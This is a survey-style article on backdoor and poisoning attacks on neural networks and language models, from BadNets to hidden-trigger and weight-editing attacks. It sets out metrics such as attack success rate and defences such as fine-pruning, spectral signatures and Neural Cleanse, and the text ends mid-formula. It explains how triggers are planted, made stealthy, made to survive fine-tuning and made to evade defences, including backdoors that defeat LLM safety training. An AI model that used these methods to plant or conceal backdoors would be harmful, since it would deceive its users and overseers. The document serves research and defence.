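# Backdoor attacks on neural networks and language models, from BadNets to parameter editing

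## What a backdoor is and how attacks are measured

In machine learning, a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a small patch on an image, an odd word in a sentence, or a property of the whole text, such as its writing style. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the target behaviour, which is what the model does when the trigger appears. For example, a road-sign classifier might classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, or a chatbot might answer a request it would normally refuse. On inputs without the trigger, the model works as its owner expects. Some researchers use the word "trojan" instead of "backdoor".

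*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the first well-known backdoor attack on a neural network. In its threat model, the user does not fully trust the model's supplier, so they test the model's accuracy on held-out examples and accept it if the score is high enough. The backdoored model passes because none of those examples contains the trigger.

### Two neighbouring attacks

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues call such inputs bugs in non-malicious models. Someone crafting an adversarial example has to find a weakness the model already has, whereas a backdoor attacker creates the weakness and can choose the trigger. Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to remain possible even if the problem of adversarial examples were solved, because neural networks are meant to recognize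 properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently.

Poisoning is the broader category of attacks on training, and many poisoning attacks use no trigger. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish three aims in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST. Availability poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, which the owner can usually see in routine performance figures. Targeted poisoning changes the answer on a few specific inputs. Backdoor poisoning makes the model misbehave on any input that carries the trigger, so the attacker normally has to influence both the training data and, later, the model's inputs.

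### Training, and the parts of a language model

A neural network is a very large function with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with known answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Training from scratch takes a lot of computation, so most people start from pre-trained weights, which someone else has trained on a huge body of general data and released. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a smaller dataset for their own task. In 2017, Gu and colleagues put training from scratch at weeks on many graphics processors and fine-tuning at a few hours on one. Starting from pre-trained weights saves this time, but it means that strangers handled the data or the weights first.

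Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Attention layers then combine information from different positions in the text, using weights that set how much each token counts. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and researchers who edit models often look for stored associations in these layers.

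Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, found that attention in backdoored transformers shifts towards trigger tokens. In one example, it moved from "brilliant" to the trigger, the harmless-looking word "entirely". Attackers can also edit parts of a model directly. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, describe one attack that alters only the trigger word's embedding, and a family of methods that rewrite chosen feed-forward weights.

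### What the attacker can reach

A threat model states what an attacker can see and change. Three recur in this field, here in order of access to the model.

In data poisoning, the attacker controls some of the training data and adds or alters examples without touching the model. The attack works on whatever model the victim trains on that data. Sometimes the attacker cannot choose the labels either. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus tools label it. A clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example has a correct label, typically needs more poisoned examples to work.

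An attacker who controls the training run and hands over the trained model has many more options. They can poison the data, change the training objective, or adjust any other training setting. If they release pre-trained weights with a backdoor meant to survive the user's fine-tuning, the attack is called weight poisoning.

An attacker with write access to finished weights takes a model somebody else has trained and changes its parameters directly. Gu and colleagues already allowed their malicious trainer to set parameters by hand. Model editing, which changes a small, chosen part of the parameters to alter one behaviour, later made this a separate threat model. For open models, this is not the most privileged of the three positions, because anyone can download one from a model hub such as Hugging Face, alter the copy and upload it again.

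In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues complain that researchers mix these situations up and then compare attacks that assumed quite different powers. They instead sort attacks by what the attacker releases: a dataset, a general pre-trained model, or a model already fine-tuned for a task. Unlike sorting by access alone, this shows how much the attacker knows. Someone who releases a finished spam filter knows what the user will do with it, but someone who poisons a general model does not. Newer papers describe the attacker's knowledge with some care. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), the attacker supplies the model, knows the kind of task and the software around it, and can plant a trigger in a file the model may read, but never sees the data the developer uses to train the model further.

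### Attack success rate, with a worked example

Two numbers appear in almost every paper. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of eligible triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. The word "eligible" carries a lot of weight. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, build it into their formula, which in simplified form is:

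$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs not truly in the target class that the model puts there}}{\text{all triggered inputs not truly in the target class}}$$

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels reviews as negative or positive, and an attacker wants a trigger to make it label every review as positive. Testers insert the trigger into 500 negative and 500 positive reviews. The classifier labels 480 of the negative reviews as positive, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 480 out of 500, or 96%.

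Suppose the testers had also counted the 500 positive reviews, and all of them stayed positive. They would report 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. The error is only two points because the attack is strong. If a weak trigger flipped just 50 negative reviews, the true ASR would be 10%, but counting all the reviews would give 55%. A trigger that did nothing would still score about half. Some researchers avoid this problem by reporting a "label flip rate", which *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) defines over samples that were not originally in the target class.

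*A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) reports an experiment close to this example, on an older kind of network that reads text in sequence. The attack aimed to make the network classify negative reviews as positive. The experiment tested each trigger sentence on 300 reviews containing it and averaged five runs per setting.

Attacks on language models that write free text need a different measure of success. Wencong You notes in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Natural Language Processing* that, for translation or question answering, evaluators count how often the output contains the attacker's exact phrase. For attacks meant to break a model's safety training, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts a success whenever the model does not refuse a harmful request. Which requests are counted also matters, because answering a request that the model would have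 answered anyway is not evidence of a backdoor.

Some of the 96% may be ordinary error, because classifiers make mistakes without a backdoor and adding a trigger to a review can confuse even a clean model. To measure this, the testers should train a clean model on the same data without the poison and give it the same triggered reviews. If it labels 8% of the negative ones positive (40 out of 500), the backdoor accounts for about 88 of the 96 percentage points, which readers can work out only if they have both figures.

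This is not pedantry. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, ran the comparison on published attacks and found that the clean model sometimes did most of the "attacker's" work. Their results for BERT, an early pre-trained transformer, on a standard sentiment test show how much depends on the trigger:

| Trigger | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference |
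|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted fixed word | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 points |
| Sentence structure | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 points |
| Biblical style | 79.98% | 94.70% | 14.72 points |

On a hate-speech dataset, a poetic style had an attack success rate of 90.04% on the backdoored model and 88.55% on the clean one, so the backdoor added only about 1.5 points. Shen and colleagues attribute the clean model's high rate partly to rewritten sentences that no longer resemble the training data, and partly to rewriting that changes a sentence's meaning, so that the "wrong" label is correct. They propose measuring a backdoor's strength by the difference between the two models' rates. That seems right for judging the backdoor, though an attacker who only wants to fool the classifier would not care how much of the 90% came from the backdoor.

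### Poisoning rate, false triggers and persistence

An ASR from data poisoning should also be reported with the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker controls. In the LSTM experiments above, this rate ranged from 0.5% to 5%, or 50 to 500 reviews. Cui and colleagues recommend testing an attack at several rates, because a higher rate tends to raise the ASR but may hurt clean accuracy and makes discovery more likely.

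The false trigger rate is how often a backdoor activates without the full trigger. Yang and colleagues introduced it after examining a backdoor whose trigger was a long sentence about seeing a film with friends at a nearby cinema. The full sentence activated the backdoor on 95.97% of reviews. Two shorter versions, like sentences real reviewers often write, activated it on 94.41% and 92.65%, and a third on 39.59%. Ordinary users would soon activate such a backdoor by accident and complain.

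More recent papers often use the term in a simpler sense, for how often the target behaviour appears on ordinary inputs. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports tests with 5,000 general queries and 1,000 triggered ones. Single-word triggers fired falsely on 0.8% to 1.2% of the general queries, depending on the model, and two-word combinations on 0.2% to 0.3%. These percentages are not comparable with those of Yang and colleagues, who inserted the fragments into every test review. Their percentages measure the chance of a false alarm when a fragment is present, but not how often fragments appear in real use.

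Persistence is whether the backdoor still works after further training. The usual test is to fine-tune the backdoored model on clean data and measure the ASR again. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* uses a longer test, in which the developer first fine-tunes the model on examples and then trains it by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. It also counts completed tasks separately, so that readers can distinguish a faded backdoor from a change in how well the model performs its tasks.

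### What "stealthy" and "efficient" can mean

Researchers call attacks stealthy for at least four reasons, and an attack can be stealthy in one way and glaring in another.

- In the input, the trigger should not look odd to a person or a filter. A common check is perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text.
- In the training data, the poisoned examples should escape an inspection, which is easier when there are few of them and their labels are right.
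- In ordinary behaviour, clean accuracy should stay high and false triggers rare.
- In the weights, nothing should stand out to somebody who examines the parameters. Zhou and colleagues note that editing methods which bolt on extra parameters are easy to spot for this reason.

The film-review triggers show that hiding a backdoor from the people who run a system is a different problem from hiding it from the people who use it. Yang and colleagues found that a perplexity check ranked an inserted rare word among the most suspicious tenth of words in a text, but users would almost never type such a word by accident. The same check missed the long sentence, but fragments of that sentence also activated the backdoor, so users could trigger it by accident.

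An attack that looks stealthy when measured by perplexity may still have changed the meaning of the text. Cui and colleagues compared four attacks on sentiment data. Inserting a rare word raised average perplexity by 413, while rewriting sentences into a fixed grammatical structure lowered it by 167, so the rewritten text looked more natural than the original. But the rewritten sentences scored only 66 for similarity in meaning to their originals, against 93 for those with the inserted word.

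"Efficient" is just as ambiguous. It can refer to the number of poisoned examples, the number of parameters changed, the time the attack takes or the computer memory it needs. The number of poisoned examples also differs from the poisoning rate, since a rate of 0.5% means 50 documents in a dataset of ten thousand reviews but five million in a dataset of a billion web pages. The attack that Yang and colleagues propose is efficient in the number of parameters it changes, because it modifies only the embeddings of the trigger words, a tiny part of the model. It is not especially efficient in other respects, because it starts from a model that the attacker has already fine-tuned in full and still needs training examples.

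## Visible image patches and outsourced training, 2017–2018

By 2017, neural networks had overtaken older methods of recognizing images, and people who could not afford to train one either paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded pre-trained weights. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sold computing for training. As one sign of demand, Gu and colleagues report that the price of an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors reached its maximum of $144 an hour two days before the 2017 deadline of NIPS, then the largest machine learning conference.

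Downloading pre-trained networks was more informal. The most popular source for image networks was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page that linked to 39 models. An entry could include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model file, so that users could check they had received the right file. Gu and colleagues found 22 entries with no hash, and one popular model whose hash did not match its file. None of the 24 comments under that model mentioned the mismatch. The model's author had probably forgotten to update the hash, but an attacker who swapped the file might also have gone unnoticed. Even a correct hash does not protect users from a publisher who plants a backdoor before computing the hash.

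Several groups raised this concern within months of each other. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) considered a company that buys a trained network and knows nothing about how the vendor trained it. *A survey of backdoor attacks and defences* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists a forerunner from 2013, A. Geigel's "Neural network Trojan".

### BadNets: digits and road signs

The customer usually specifies the network's structure, so they would notice if an attacker added a second network to detect the trigger and overrule the first. Gu and colleagues showed that data poisoning alone could teach a single standard network both the ordinary task and the backdoor, without changing its structure. They added copies of some training images to the training set, with the trigger stamped on and the label changed.

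Their first experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, on which a clean network was right 99.5% of the time. The trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner. That corner was dark in every ordinary image, so no real digit could activate the backdoor by accident. Gu and colleagues used the single pixel to try all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. On clean images, the backdoored networks' error was at most 0.17 percentage points above the clean network's, and occasionally a little below it. On triggered images, their ASR was at least 99.91%. In a harder version, the trigger made the network read every digit as the next one up, and the ASR was 99.44%.

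These attacks poisoned a large share of the training data. Gu and colleagues remark that the attack worked even when triggered images made up "only" 10% of the training set. An attacker who runs the training can easily add that many, but it would be hard to slip them into somebody else's data.

The second experiment used photographs of American traffic signs taken from a car. The network had to find each sign and classify it as a stop sign, a speed limit or a warning. The triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The networks backdoored with these triggers classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs, respectively, as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. The paper's introduction gives the loss of accuracy as less than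 1%, which is true for the square and the flower but not for the bomb. The bomb network also recognized only 76.3% of real speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the network without a backdoor, so a customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

Gu and colleagues then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used only one photograph, but it showed that a backdoor trained with digitally pasted squares could respond to a physical object.

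In another version of the attack, the trigger made the network assign a sign to a random wrong class, and accuracy on triggered signs fell to 1.3%. A network without the backdoor scored 82.0% on signs with the same sticker, 8 points below its score on signs without it, so the sticker alone caused some of the drop in accuracy and the backdoor caused nearly all the rest.

Gu and colleagues also looked inside the networks. Each layer is made up of units called neurons, and a neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. In the digit networks, some of the first layer's filters, which pick out small visual features, had specialized in detecting the trigger. They found no such filters in the early layers of the sign networks, but three groups of neurons in the last image-processing layer were active only when the trigger was present. Both the attackers and the first defenders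 quickly made use of these neurons.

### The transfer to Swedish signs

In the hardest test, a user downloaded the American network and adapted it to Swedish signs. The user kept the image-processing layers and retrained the later layers on clean Swedish data with five classes. The attacker could no longer aim for a particular answer because the old classes were gone, so the attack counted as successful if accuracy fell when the trigger appeared.

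| Swedish network built from | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored network, trigger neurons moderately strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored network, trigger neurons strengthened most | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The backdoor survived retraining in a weak form. The trigger lowered the retrained network's accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with 2.5 for the honestly trained network, so about 11 points are due to the backdoor. The abstract reports a drop of 25%. Gu and colleagues reached that figure only by scaling up the weights that feed the trigger neurons in the American network before the user retrained it. With moderate strengthening, accuracy on triggered signs was 45.1%, 25.1 points below the honestly trained network's 70.2%.

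The paper reports that this lowers clean accuracy by 3%, but its results show a larger drop. Accuracy falls to 68.3%, which is 4.4 points below the honest network and 6.6 points below the backdoored network before strengthening. At the strongest setting, the network classifies 59.4% of ordinary signs correctly, and the user would probably discard it.

The earliest backdoor research already included direct weight changes. Gu and colleagues used them to strengthen a backdoor they had created with poisoned data, and later researchers developed hand-editing weights into a standalone attack. The transfer test was also an early case of weight poisoning.

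### An attacker who can only add data

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a far less powerful attacker, such as a dishonest member of a data collection team. This attacker can add a few images to the training set but knows neither the rest of the data nor the type of network being trained. The target was a face recognition system of the kind that unlocks office doors, trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The goal was to make the system identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as a chosen person.

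With 57 doctored images showing medium-sized, fully visible glasses, the attack success rate was about 90%. Chen, Liu and colleagues counted a success only if the network's confidence was above 0.85, which is stricter than usual. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for a clean network. Wearing the wrong glasses never triggered the backdoor.

The figure of about 50 examples depends heavily on the glasses. To hide the poison from anyone inspecting the data, the attackers also tried making the glasses faint in the training images and using them at full strength during the attack. With 57 poisoned images, this worked more than 90% of the time for purple sunglasses but only 7.25% of the time for large black-framed glasses. The attack needed 577 images before every pair worked more than 90% of the time. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses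 are easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

Fifty-seven images out of 600,000 is a poisoning rate below 0.01%, but the share within the target class is much higher. The average person in the dataset had roughly 470 pictures, so 57 more would make up about a tenth of the pictures labelled with that person's name. The higher share matters for two of the 2018 defences, which examine the training data one class at a time.

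The paper also describes an attack that uses only five poisoned images. The trigger is one particular photograph, and the poisoned images are copies of it with slight noise and a false name. In ten trials, the attack always worked on both the photograph and new noisy copies of it. But it comes close to making the network memorize a picture, and it is much less useful to an attacker than a pair of glasses that anyone can wear.

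Results with real glasses were mixed. Five of the researchers' friends were photographed from five angles in each of two pairs of glasses. The poison for each test included 20 photographs of the other four people as well as digitally edited faces. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for the attack to work on every photograph of two people, but even 200 were not enough for the other three. With reading glasses, 80 poisoned images were enough for the attack to work on at least one of each person's five photographs, or 20%. That may be enough for an intruder who can try several angles at a door, but it is well below the 90% success rate in the digital tests.

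Chen, Liu and colleagues also tested some simple defences. Counting the images per person did not reveal the poisoning, because the counts already varied widely in the clean data. Discarding the 5% of images farthest from the average image removed none of the poisoned ones. Using a network whose early layers came from clean pre-training made some triggers harder to plant. With this network, the faint purple sunglasses needed 1,154 poisoned images to exceed a 95% attack success rate, but the five-image attack still worked every time.

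### An attacker who has the model but not the data

A third group, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017), wrote *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, a Purdue University report that they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2018. They instead assumed an attacker who downloads a finished network, changes it and republishes it. Such an attacker normally lacks the original training data, because publishers rarely release it. People were already downloading published models. The group's conference slides mention over 16,000 downloads of Mozilla's speech recognizer DeepSpeech in two months.

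The attack derives the trigger from the network itself. The attacker picks the trigger's shape and position, and an algorithm computes the contents that most strongly excite a few neurons inside the network. Further training then ties those neurons to the target behaviour. In place of the missing training data, the attacker uses artificial inputs derived from the network, which help preserve its normal performance. Retraining on outside pictures with the trigger had worked badly by comparison. On faces the network already knew, the trigger succeeded only 36% of the time, because the existing associations were too strong.

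Liu, Ma and colleagues attacked four classifiers, which recognized faces, spoken digits, ages and the attitude of a sentence, and a fifth network that steered a simulated car. Across the four classifiers, the ASR averaged 96.58% on data from the original collections and 97.15% on outside data. Clean accuracy fell by a little over 2 points on average. The sentence classifier, whose trigger was a sequence of five words in a 64-word input, had an ASR of 90.8%, an early sign that the method was not limited to images. The simulated car drifted off the road when it passed a billboard carrying the trigger.

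The abstract says that the attack takes "minutes to hours", and the paper later says a single day. This is right for four of the networks, but producing the artificial training inputs for the face network took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. That was on an ordinary laptop, so the attack still needed little computation compared with the weeks or months that the paper gives for training the original.

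The attack also succeeded less often when the trigger was less visible. In one series of tests on the face network, the attackers gradually made the stamp more transparent. Success on faces from the original collection fell from 98.8% with a solid stamp to 36.2% with one that was 70% transparent. On strangers' faces it fell only to 91.0%, presumably because the network had no strong prediction for the trigger to override.

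They also ran a transfer test, retraining the age network to recognize gender. The retrained network's accuracy was 76.2% without the trigger and 56.0% with it, compared with 76.7% and 74.8% for a clean network. With two classes, 56% is not much better than chance. As with the Swedish signs, the backdoor no longer produced its target label but could still reduce accuracy.

### Fine-pruning

The first defence against these attacks came partly from the BadNets team. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) targeted backdoors that use neurons active only when the trigger is present. The network's owner runs clean data through it and removes the least active neurons one by one until accuracy starts to fall. Engineers already used this technique, called pruning, to make networks smaller. When the defenders stopped at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, pruning cut the ASR from 99% to 0% for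 a face recognition backdoor, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

They then considered an attacker who expects pruning. Such an attacker can train the network so that the backdoor and the ordinary task share the same neurons, leaving the dormant neurons as decoys for pruning to remove. When they pruned a face network attacked this way, its accuracy on clean inputs fell below 23% before the backdoor stopped working.

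Fine-tuning on clean data has the opposite weakness. It barely changes dormant neurons, since they play no part in the answers that the training corrects, so it can leave an ordinary backdoor alone. But when the backdoor shares neurons with the main task, fine-tuning changes them. Fine-pruning does both, first removing the dormant neurons and then fine-tuning what is left. These are the success rates that remained:

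| System and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, original attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, attacker expects pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, original attack | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, attacker expects pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, original attack | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, attacker expects pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

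Clean accuracy dropped by at most 0.2 points, and the fine-tuning took minutes. The traffic-sign figures look poor partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker.

For the speech test, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg took the task and trigger from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* but planted the backdoor by ordinary data poisoning. Their attack succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 100% in the original paper. The 2% success rate after fine-pruning is therefore weak evidence of how well the defense would work against a trigger computed from the network's own neurons. They acknowledged that all their networks were of one broad type, built for images and similar data. They also could not rule out an attacker supplying weights from which fine-tuning would never remove the backdoor, a possibility that gave later attackers a specific goal.

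### Looking for the poison in the training data

Fine-pruning is meant for people who receive a finished network, while two defences from November 2018 are meant for people who train their own network on data they do not trust, the situation Chen, Liu and colleagues had exploited. Both defences detect poisoned pictures by how the trained network processes them. The pictures may look ordinary to a person or a simple filter, but a network that has learned the backdoor must process them differently from other pictures in their class.

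Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a statistical test. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records how one of its later layers represents each example, as a list of numbers $R(x_i)$. For each class, the defender computes the average $\bar{R}$ and the direction $v$ in which the class varies most, and gives every example a score:

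$$s_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

If a class contains a small group of examples that lies far from the rest, that group largely determines the direction $v$, so its members get high scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples, somewhat more than the number they think could be poisoned, and trains a new network from scratch.

Tran and colleagues also prove when this has to work. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ a limit on how much each group varies in any direction. The test separates the groups almost completely if their averages $\mu$ are far enough apart:

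$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poisoned}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

For a class that is 10% poison, the averages must lie about 8σ apart, and for 5% about 11σ. The authors call the exact constant somewhat arbitrary, but the guarantee does require a wider separation when there is less poison.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 images in each of ten classes, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The triggers were single pixels and small shapes. The test removed every poisoned image in 9 of the 16 main experiments. In the worst experiment it missed 57 of 250, but these were too few to rebuild the backdoor. The ASR fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class to make the clean images more varied. It did not work on raw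 pixels, which is consistent with the failure of the outlier filter that Chen, Liu and colleagues had tried.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used a similar observation in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. A network may label both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit", but for different reasons. Their method takes the activations of the last hidden layer for all examples with a given label, compresses them, and splits them into two clusters with a standard algorithm. On handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews with a signature added at the end, it put poisoned and clean examples in different clusters more than 99% of the time.

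The algorithm always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. A clean class tended to split roughly in half, while a poisoned one gave a small cluster and a large one. The defender can also train a new network without the suspect cluster and see how it labels those examples, or inspect the images directly. Thumbnails from the suspect cluster of "speed limits" showed stop signs with notes on them. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues stress that their method needs no trusted data, whereas the defences in *Neural Trojans* required at least 10,000 verified images for the digits alone.

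Clustering was less reliable when the trigger was fainter. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that splitting the data into two clusters can separate the poison perfectly on digits and CIFAR-10 if the trigger is easy to see, but fails in many other cases, such as a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues had used spectral signatures to remove backdoors with single-pixel triggers from the same dataset, so the two defences do not fail in exactly the same cases. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) revisits spectral signatures for models that work with program code.

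Neither method helps a user who downloads finished weights and never sees the training data. Both had also been tested on crude attacks that used a visible trigger and a false label, which encourage a network to represent poisoned examples differently from clean ones. Tran and colleagues wrote that an undetectable attack would have to avoid leaving such a trace, and about a year later one came close. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images lay close to the clean ones in the network's representation. The experimenters ran the spectral test on the class they knew was poisoned, where 100 of the 800 images were poisoned, and let it flag 135. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images.

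## Image triggers that are hidden or change with the input, 2018–2021

Anyone who looks through the training data may notice a fixed patch, or notice that a stop sign is labeled "speed limit". Clean-label attacks addressed this weakness. A fixed patch also works on every image, so a defender who has only the trained network can search for it. Two widely used defenses, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, exploit this, and attackers responded with triggers that differ from one image to the next.

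### Poisoned images with correct labels

A classifier trained on a small set of clean images can help find false labels in a much larger dataset. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, which first circulated in 2018, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) hid 100 mislabelled images, each marked with a patch, among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each label fitted its image. The top 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, while a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

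Putting the patch only on images that already belong to the target class keeps every label correct, but it hardly works. Only 75 poisoned images with false labels were enough for a strong backdoor, while even 1,250 with correct labels, a quarter of the target class, pushed the ASR above 50% for only one of the ten classes. Training changes a network's weights mostly in response to examples it gets wrong. If the network can already recognize a bird by its ordinary features, adding a patch to the corner of the image changes the weights little, so the network is unlikely to learn the patch as well.

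Turner and colleagues therefore made the bird harder to recognize before adding the patch. One method used a generative model to blend the picture slightly towards another class. The other made small changes like those in adversarial examples. A person still sees a bird, but the network has trouble recognizing one, so it relies on the patch. Measurements during training support this explanation. Without the patch, the network kept misclassifying the poisoned images, even though it did well on ordinary test images.

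With the second method, 75 correctly labelled images gave an ASR above 50% for half of the classes. A more realistic version used a faint patch and assumed that the victim randomly flips and crops the training images, as many people do. It needed at least 300 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set. After training, the attacker could still show the patch at full strength, as Chen, Liu and colleagues had done with their faint glasses. This raised the ASR to nearly 100% wherever the faint patch had given more than 20%.

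The attacker in these experiments only added data, but knew what type of network the victim would train and had similar images to work with. When the attacker prepared the poison using a different dataset and network, the attack was weaker but still worked better than pasting patches on correctly labelled images.

*HaS-Nets* (2020), a defence for people who train on data collected from others, later reduced the ASR of the version that uses a generative model. With a quarter of the target class poisoned, the ASR fell from 93% to 12% on CIFAR-10 and from 61% to 11% on a set of clothing pictures.

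### A trigger that never appears in the training data

Turner and colleagues' poisoned images still contain the patch, even if it is faint. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash removed it from the poisoned images. Their attack targets users who download a pre-trained network and fine-tune it. Each poisoned image looks like an ordinary member of the target class and has the correct label, but tiny changes to its pixels give it nearly the same internal representation as an image of another class with the patch on it. When the user fine-tunes the network to put the poisoned images in the target class, it learns to put images with the patch there too. The attacker does not have to reveal the patch until using it on the fine-tuned network.

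In the main experiment, the network distinguished two kinds of ImageNet photographs, such as warplanes and French bulldogs in one hand-picked pair. With 100 poisoned images and randomly chosen pairs, accuracy on clean photographs was 98.2%. On photographs with the patch it fell to 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for a network trained without poison. Since there are only two classes, the ASR was about 56%. Hiding the trigger weakened the attack only slightly in this setting, since BadNets-style poison, with a visible patch and false labels, left an accuracy of 42.4% on patched photographs.

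The attack was less effective on harder tasks. In a network with 20 classes, 400 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 69.3% when the attack had to disguise images from one particular class, but only 30.7% when it had to disguise images from any class. In a network with 1,000 classes, 400 poisoned images gave a success rate of 36% for one particular class.

The attack's success also depends on how much of the network the user retrains. The attacker designs the poison around the representation in one layer, and retraining changes that representation. When the user retrained three layers instead of one, accuracy on triggered photographs rose from 50.4% to 64.6%. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the attack fails on networks trained from scratch. It introduces the first hidden-trigger attack that works on such networks, which alters images so that training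 on them pushes the weights in the direction the attacker wants.

### Neural Cleanse: searching for the smallest trigger

Spectral signatures and activation clustering need the training data, but *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is meant for users who have only the trained network and some clean, correctly labelled images.

Their idea is that a backdoor creates a shortcut. In a clean network, turning every kind of image into, say, a "speed limit" takes a large change. In a backdoored one, it takes no more than the trigger. For each class $y_t$, the method therefore looks for the smallest pattern that sends nearly all images to that class:

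$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(y_t,\ f((1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta)\big)+\lambda\,|m|$$

Here $f$ is the network, $\Delta$ holds the colours of the pattern, and the mask $m$ sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel of the image $x$. The first term is small when the network puts the altered images in class $y_t$. The second penalizes large patterns, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The defender repeats the search for every class and checks whether one pattern is abnormally small. The anomaly index measures how far that pattern's size is from the median, relative to the typical spread, and a value above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

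Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks, four made by the BadNets method and two face networks from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. The method also wrongly flagged the classes for 23 of the 1,283 people in one face network and for one person in another.

For the BadNets-style networks, the reconstructed pattern resembled the real trigger and was in the same place. For the other two, it looked quite different and was roughly 6 to 11 times smaller, but it set off the same backdoor. A defender can repair a network by fine-tuning it on images that have the reconstructed pattern added but keep their correct labels. One pass over a small dataset of this kind lowered the ASR to 6.7% or less in all six networks, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. The same short training on clean images alone left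 the ASR above 93% in the four BadNets-style networks.

Wang and colleagues measured the limits of their search. In a traffic-sign network, a square trigger covering more than about a fifth of the image no longer stood out as unusually small. The outlier test also became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoors. Finding a trigger that works only on images of certain classes requires a separate search for each pair of classes, which takes much longer.

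### STRIP: blending the input

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each input for a trigger while the network is in use. It blends the incoming image with each of, for example, 100 random clean images and compares the network's predictions for the blends. The predictions for an ordinary handwritten 8 vary because the blends look like many different digits, but if the 8 carries a trigger for "7", the network keeps predicting 7.

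Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, turns this into a score. With $N$ blends, and $p_{n,i}$ for the probability that the network gives to class $i$ on blend $n$, the score is:

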